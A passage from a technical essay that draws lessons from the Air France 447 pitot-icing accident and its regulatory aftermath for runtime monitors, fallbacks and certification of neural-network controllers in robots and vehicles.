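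| Wang and colleagues | depth camera, joint and inertial sensors | yes | the camera only |
| Zongo and Wei | satellite positions and speeds, heading | yes | all except heading |

Two of the five studies in the table corrupted readings that the monitor itself used, as did Al-Eryani's numerical comparison of monitors on a model phone network. Tan and colleagues flew a drone with falsified position and speed readings, but they were testing a safety filter, not a learned controller. These are few experiments on the failure that matters most in the aircraft record, and each left some of the monitor's inputs intact. The pendulum's monitor has only its encoders, so if those had been corrupted, it would have had no intact readings to compare.

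### What small machines and simulators can show

The number of trials limits what any of these results can establish. If a system has survived n independent trials, the highest failure rate still consistent with that at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

f is about 26% for the ten runs in which Bansal's car stopped in time and about 19% for the VISTA's 14 test points. The flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 dive caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, so a laboratory is very unlikely to encounter a fault like that by chance.

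Simulators, unlike fleets, can produce a fault on purpose as often as needed. Airbus reproduced the Qantas dive this way once it knew what to look for. But somebody has to think of the fault, and the faults in these tests are mostly sudden and crude, such as blank images or noise. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls for harder cases in an example about a car reaching a slippery patch of road, including gradual changes, tyres the system has never encountered, and faults that look like an ordinary change in conditions. It also requires the safety case for a Simplex system to include an analysis of the sensors that its parts share.

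Small machines are better than simulators for finding what the designers left out of their equations, such as the delay between a command and its effect. Their weakness as tests is that failures do little harm and stopping is usually safe. The rover could halt in its corridor, and the simulated car braked on a road with no traffic to hit it from behind.

A walking robot's situation is more like an aircraft's when it jumps. PROOF's robot could leap across gaps and climb platforms, but Wang and colleagues did not blind it during those manoeuvres, because it cannot perform them without sight. They trained the blind mode only on ground where the robot can walk blind. In mid-leap, even a perfectly accurate gate would have no fallback to switch to. It would have to block the jump before it starts when the camera is in doubt.

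## Design and certification changes, and their counterparts for learned controllers

Most tests of learned controllers use faults that the designers thought of, and the pitot probes on flight 447 had passed tests with the same limitation. After the accident, manufacturers, airlines and regulators changed the tests, the probes, some of the cockpit logic and crew training. Their choices about what to change and what to leave alone are evidence of what they believed had gone wrong. Most of these changes have a counterpart in machines controlled by neural networks.

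### Tests that stopped short of the weather

The icing rule for the probes, Appendix C of the European certification code, described clouds of supercooled water, droplets that stay liquid below freezing point. According to the BEA, Airbus covered the rule with ten wind-tunnel tests that had wide margins. The probe heaters ran at 106 volts instead of 115, which cut the heating power by about 15%, and the air held three to four times as much water as the rule specified. Sixteen further tests went beyond the rule, and some of them used ice crystals with an assumed diameter of 1 mm. The type of Thales probe fitted to flight 447 had passed all 26 tests.

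When the BEA examined reported losses of airspeed in cruise, it found that most had happened in conditions outside Appendix C. Airbus's margins were generous, but they were margins against water. Four times as much water is a severe test of how a probe copes with droplets and gives little information about crystals at 35,000 ft. The crystal tests came closer, but they rested on a guess about crystal size and on wind tunnels that could not always reach the required conditions. Engineers worked around a tunnel's speed limit with an equivalence rule. A test that called for 190 m/s and 6.3 g of water per cubic metre could run at 161 m/s with the water content raised in proportion:

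(190 / 161) × 6.3 ≈ 7.4 g/m³.

The same mass of water then reaches the probe each second. This assumes that only the mass matters, which is reasonable for droplets. But crystals can bounce off the probe or lodge inside it, so their speed may matter too.

A learned controller tested only within its training range is in a similar position, and adding noise to familiar inputs does not test how it handles new kinds of input. The gate that Wang and colleagues built for their walking robot missed unfamiliar corruptions far more often than familiar ones.

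In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA says developers should declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network is meant to work, and test the network throughout it. The tests should include sensor noise, bad weather such as snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs designed to mislead the network. They should also cover every pair of the domain's parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five bands, form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in total, compared with nearly ten million for all ten parameters together.

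Covering pairs of parameters is a sensible shortcut, but it helps only if the list includes the parameter that causes the trouble. Engineers could have covered every pair of values for temperature, speed and droplet size without testing in ice crystals. EASA also asks developers to reassess the declared domain after testing, which is the closest equivalent to what regulators eventually did with Appendix C.

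### Replacing the probes, then the rule

The French authority had already ordered a change of probes in August 2001, after some airlines lost airspeed readings on the A330. Airlines had until the end of 2003 to replace the original Goodrich probes with either a newer Goodrich model or the Thales model that later iced over on flight 447. In a September 2007 bulletin, Airbus recommended a newer Thales model, which it said performed better in heavy water and severe icing. The November 2008 revision no longer mentioned the benefit in icing.

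The airline Air Caraïbes lost speed indications on two A330s and decided to replace the pitot probes on its whole A330 fleet. Its letter about this reached EASA in September 2008. That December, Airbus showed EASA 17 cases of temporary pitot blockage on its long-range aircraft since 2003. Nine were from 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase. EASA concluded in March 2009 that it did not need to make new probes mandatory.

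After the accident, Air France finished fitting the newer Thales probes on 11 June 2009. EASA then banned the older model from the A330 and A340 and allowed at most one of the newer Thales probes per aircraft. In August Air France put Goodrich probes in two of the three positions, and early in 2010 it decided to fit one in the third as well.

That last step made the mixed set of probes identical, but it probably removed little protection against common-cause failure because of the A330's voting rule. If ice blocked both Goodrich probes in the same way, the computers would have rejected a working Thales probe anyway, as they rejected the working vane on Lufthansa flight 1829. A single sensor of a different type is useful mainly to a monitor that treats disagreement as a reason to doubt all three.

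The same reasoning applies to a vote among three neural networks, and separate development teams may not be enough to make the networks differ. Traverse and colleagues describe this problem in flight-control hardware. As the number of component suppliers shrank, two teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick the same ones, so Airbus had the teams agree to choose different ones. Teams that train networks could just as easily start from the same public dataset or pretrained model, and would need a similar agreement. A network's own confidence is an even weaker check because, as Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU*, it shares every blind spot of the network. They are describing their own company's product, but the point doesn't depend on it.

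Changing the rule took much longer than changing the probes. EASA tightened its technical standard for pitot probes in October 2009 and began imposing special conditions on new aircraft types. In March 2011 it proposed that probes must work normally in ice crystals and in mixtures of crystals and supercooled water. The FAA adopted rules of this kind in November 2014 and EASA in March 2015, more than 13 years after the French order of 2001. Part of the delay came from not knowing enough about these clouds, which EASA began a research project to measure in 2011. For a learned controller, retraining the network on a newly discovered failure is likewise quicker than finding out what else lies outside the declared domain.

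Regulators kept their estimate of how dangerous the failure was. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" classification. Yet EASA's guidance defined an unsafe condition as including a workload so heavy that the crew "cannot be relied upon" to perform accurately. Test pilots who know which failure is coming are poorly placed to judge whether a crew could still perform accurately. In Landman and colleagues' stall experiment, pilots did much worse when the stall surprised them.

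### Speeds that need no pitot probe

Airbus offers a backup speed scale on the A320 and A330 families. It replaces the airspeed display once the crew has switched off all three air data references (ADRs), and its coloured bands, based on the angle of attack, show whether the aircraft is flying too slowly, safely or too fast. Pilots may use it only below 25,000 ft, so it could not have guided the crew of flight 447 at cruising altitude. The limit makes sense because a small error in the angle of attack distorts the speed estimate much more in cruise than on approach. Boeing's 787, in service since 2011, and Airbus's A350, in service since 2015, can display a numerical speed worked out mainly from the angle of attack, by the kind of calculation the lift equation allows.

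The BEA also recommended that EASA and the FAA consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit. It argued that only a direct reading would let a crew quickly identify a stall.

Checking air data against a different kind of sensor predates the Flight 447 accident. Traverse and colleagues explain that when only one air data and inertial unit remains, the computers check it partly against an accelerometer. Far outside the certified envelope, they switch to a simple law that uses only the positions of the stick and the control surfaces. Airbus thus relied on physically different measurements where voting was no longer possible. The accident suggests that such a check is also useful while all three units are working, because they can still all be wrong at the same time.

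For a learned controller, the counterpart is a monitor whose sensors fail for different reasons from the network's, and a fallback that doesn't need the suspect sensor. The switch that Ren and colleagues built for humanoid robots met both conditions for the terrain map. Independent sensors are often cruder, so the monitor needs wider thresholds and will detect only larger errors. Their independence also depends on the hazard, since cold and wet weather can disable vanes as well as pitot probes.

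The BEA also recommended that EASA review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. The warning had stopped below 60 kt because the computers treated the angle-of-attack vanes' readings as invalid. Designers of learned systems could easily repeat this mistake. A filter that discards implausible readings will also discard correct ones when the machine is in an extreme state, such as when a robot is falling over, leaving the monitor without data when it is most needed. The filter should therefore reject an extreme reading only if another sensor contradicts it.

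### Naming the fault at handover

In 2006 Traverse and colleagues wrote of the Airbus design, "The crew is clearly warned about the status of the control law." On flight 447 the display did show such a warning, "PROT LOST", but it did not indicate that the airspeed readings were wrong. The BEA recommended that EASA study giving crews a dedicated warning whenever a specific monitoring function triggers. It also asked for a visual warning of an approaching stall in addition to the audible one.

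A runtime monitor can easily report why it triggered, because it records which of its tests failed. If the A330 had reported "airspeeds disagree" at 2:10:05, the crew would have had the name of the procedure they needed. A learned gate that outputs a single score between 0 and 1 does not provide a reason, which is an argument for keeping a few explicit checks beside it.

The message should report the evidence without a diagnosis, which may be wrong. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the message wrongly indicated a fault in the one working vane. A message that vanes 1 and 2 disagreed with vane 3 would have been less definite but more useful.

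EASA's 2024 concept paper covers a related handover in systems that pilots or air traffic controllers speak to. If such a system determines that it no longer understands its user well enough, it should announce that it will suspend speech, name the alternatives, and confirm that the fallback is working. EASA says that simply muting the system is not acceptable. These are good requirements for any degraded mode, though the passage does not require the system to explain why it is suspending speech.

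### When the automation may return

After flight 447, the BEA asked EASA to review whether crews should have to re-engage the flight director themselves, partly because re-engaging it would prompt them to check its commands. It also asked that the guidance bars disappear, or give suitable orders, whenever the stall warning sounds.

In December 2010, EASA had already told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds, because of the risk of a sudden pitch movement. The same wait applied to the flight director on flight 447 would have suppressed all its early reappearances, none of which lasted 30 seconds. The bars would have returned at about 2:11:17 at the earliest, when the aircraft was already stalled, and would have been just as misleading. A waiting period filters out intermittent faults, but it can't detect sensors that are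 steadily wrong together, such as the two frozen vanes at Perpignan, which agreed until the aircraft was close to stalling.

A learned controller should therefore get control back only after stricter checks than agreement between readings. The readings should have been consistent for longer than known faults usually flicker, and a sensor of another kind should confirm them. The machine should also be well inside its safe region, as in the pendulum experiment by Nesti and colleagues. Finally, something has to check that the network's goal still makes sense, because the flight director returned with a target climb rate that nobody had chosen. Where a human supervisor is available, they can make this last check when asked to confirm the return. These checks keep the machine in the fallback longer, which matters little for a delivery robot and more for a machine whose fallback is risky.

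### What crews practise

Before the accident, an Airbus training manual stated that envelope protection made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. Air France's pilots practised stalls at low altitude when they qualified on the A320 but did not review them in recurrent training.

In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session that included high-altitude flight in alternate law, an approach to stall and a landing without airspeed indications. That September, Airbus recommended similar practice to its customers. In 2012 the BEA asked EASA to require exercises in all the degraded control laws and to include surprise in the scenarios. In November 2013 the FAA ordered US airlines to train crews in recovery from full stalls by March 2019.

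Simulators were an obstacle to that training because they did not behave like the aircraft beyond the known envelope, where flight tests had provided no data. The BEA reports that simulators also did not show pilots and instructors when they had left the envelope. Pilots could therefore learn a recovery that worked only in the simulator.

This applies directly to networks trained in simulation, including those trained to walk blind. Engineers should know where their simulator stops matching the machine, and the simulator should flag any training beyond that point. Otherwise the fallback may have learned to recover from falls simulated with the wrong physics. A network has one large advantage over a crew, which is that it can practise its degraded mode in as many simulated trials as the engineers choose to run. Most of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' simulated tests came from such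 practice.

### Rules for learned components

ASTM International's standard F3269 addresses runtime assurance most directly. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft in general. The standard describes the Simplex arrangement in aviation terms. The monitor and the fallback should work from data whose integrity the designers have established.

That is the right requirement, but its value depends on how designers establish integrity. By the standards of 2008, the A330's airspeed data was well assured because it came from three certified probes and three computers with a vote between them. Designers can show that each sensor is reliable, and that no single fault disables two of them, without ruling out that a single cloud could disable two at once.

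EASA's guidance is broader. It includes the 2024 concept paper and two later proposals, none of which is binding. EASA (2026) gives the sequence in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

| Date | Document | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | first proposed detailed specifications, in response to the EU's AI Act |
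| June 2026 | Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

EASA's guidance began to cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like the network that researchers tested for the VISTA jet, only in 2026. EASA (2026) explains in its notice on Issue 3 that advanced automation includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026. Developers also have to work out much of the method for themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a way to define an operational design domain because developers have no further guidance on how to do so.

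Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, summarise the certification guidance as requiring developers to monitor environmental conditions during operation and compare them with the training data. They list altitude, lighting, rain, snow and fog among the possible limits. The monitor needs a sensor for each of these, and the available sensors may measure the hazard badly. On the night of flight 447, crews monitored the weather with radar, which could not measure the concentration of ice crystals. The crew of an Air France A330 about 37 minutes behind found that the radar picture depended strongly on the gain setting. At maximum gain it showed a line of storms about 150 nautical miles long. That crew flew 70 to 80 miles off their route to avoid the storms, while flight 447 turned 12 degrees.

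Grosvenor and colleagues read the guidance from EASA, the FAA and the standards bodies as converging on one pattern, in which an independently designed monitor checks a learned component. But a different team can write the monitor in different code, run it on a separate computer, and still connect it to the lidar that the learned component uses, as on the rover that Nesti and colleagues tested.

The proposals for advanced automation make this more pressing. Issue 3 would allow an independent "operational oversight system" to replace the human supervisor, according to an unofficial summary in mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Such a system would not be startled or distracted, but if it used the same sensors as the network, faulty readings would affect both, whereas a pilot can at least feel the airframe shake. EASA's conference paper suggests questions that regulators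 could ask applicants, including whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and whether the expected human role is realistic in them. Regulators could also ask which sensors the controller, the monitor and the fallback share, which would address the failure that recurs in the aircraft investigations.

### How far the aircraft precedent transfers

One reason to rely on the precedent is that its main problems concern information. A monitor cannot detect false readings that are consistent with each other, whether it is in an airliner or a warehouse robot. Another reason is that handovers can fail even in an airliner, where conditions are favorable. An A330 is stable enough to hold its path in alternate law with nobody touching the stick, its crew is trained, and it cruises high enough to give them minutes to react. Handovers should fail more often where these conditions are missing.

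That argument works well for handovers to people. A humanoid robot whose balance controller has stopped is roughly an inverted pendulum, and its lean grows as

x(t) = x₀ · cosh(t / T),  T = √(h/g),

where x is how far the centre of mass has moved from its balance point, h is its height and g is gravity. At an assumed height of 0.9 m, T is about 0.3 seconds, and a lean of 1 cm reaches 20 cm in about 1.1 seconds. The pilots in the stall experiment needed 2.0 seconds for a first control movement even when they knew what was coming. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. For the robot, naming a person as the fallback would be a formality.

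The argument is weaker for automatic fallbacks, because much of the aircraft record involves human failings that software doesn't share, such as panicking, forgetting procedures or misreading a display. Flight 447 is therefore not evidence against degraded modes in general. The accidents are also a biased sample. In the 16 earlier icing incidents that Airbus knew of, every aircraft landed. Counting flight 447, crews coped in 16 cases out of 17, and the true proportion was probably higher, since airlines reported more past events after the accident drew attention to them.

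Copying the aircraft's design too literally would be dangerous. An A330 that loses its air data leaves the pilot in charge because the pilot is supposed to be the most dependable part of what remains. If a robot's safety filter switched itself off whenever its sensors disagreed, it would leave an untrusted network in charge, probably reading the same bad sensors. A learned system has to remove the network at that point too, so it needs a fallback that works without the lost measurements. A rover in a corridor can stop, but for a drone above a crowd or a humanoid on a staircase, engineers may have to design a safe fallback from scratch. Airbus already had one available, since its aircraft could revert to flying much like a conventional aircraft.

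The remaining difference is experience, since airliner fleets log millions of flight hours. Suppose a company runs 100 robots for 2,000 hours each a year, or 200,000 robot-hours in total. A year without an accident would show, at the 95% level, only that the rate is below about

3 / 200,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is roughly 400 times the Qantas rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. Demonstrating the Qantas rate by operation alone would take the company about four centuries. Robots are much cheaper to crash than airliners, so many of them will not need to be that safe, but their makers can't borrow aviation's record as evidence that the pattern works.

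A small fleet has to learn from near misses instead, and the probe incidents show how that can fail. Airbus analysed each of the 16 incidents and found that the systems had operated as designed. The stall warning had sounded in six of them. But the design relied on the crew, so checking that the equipment had worked properly could not show how close any of the crews had come to losing control.
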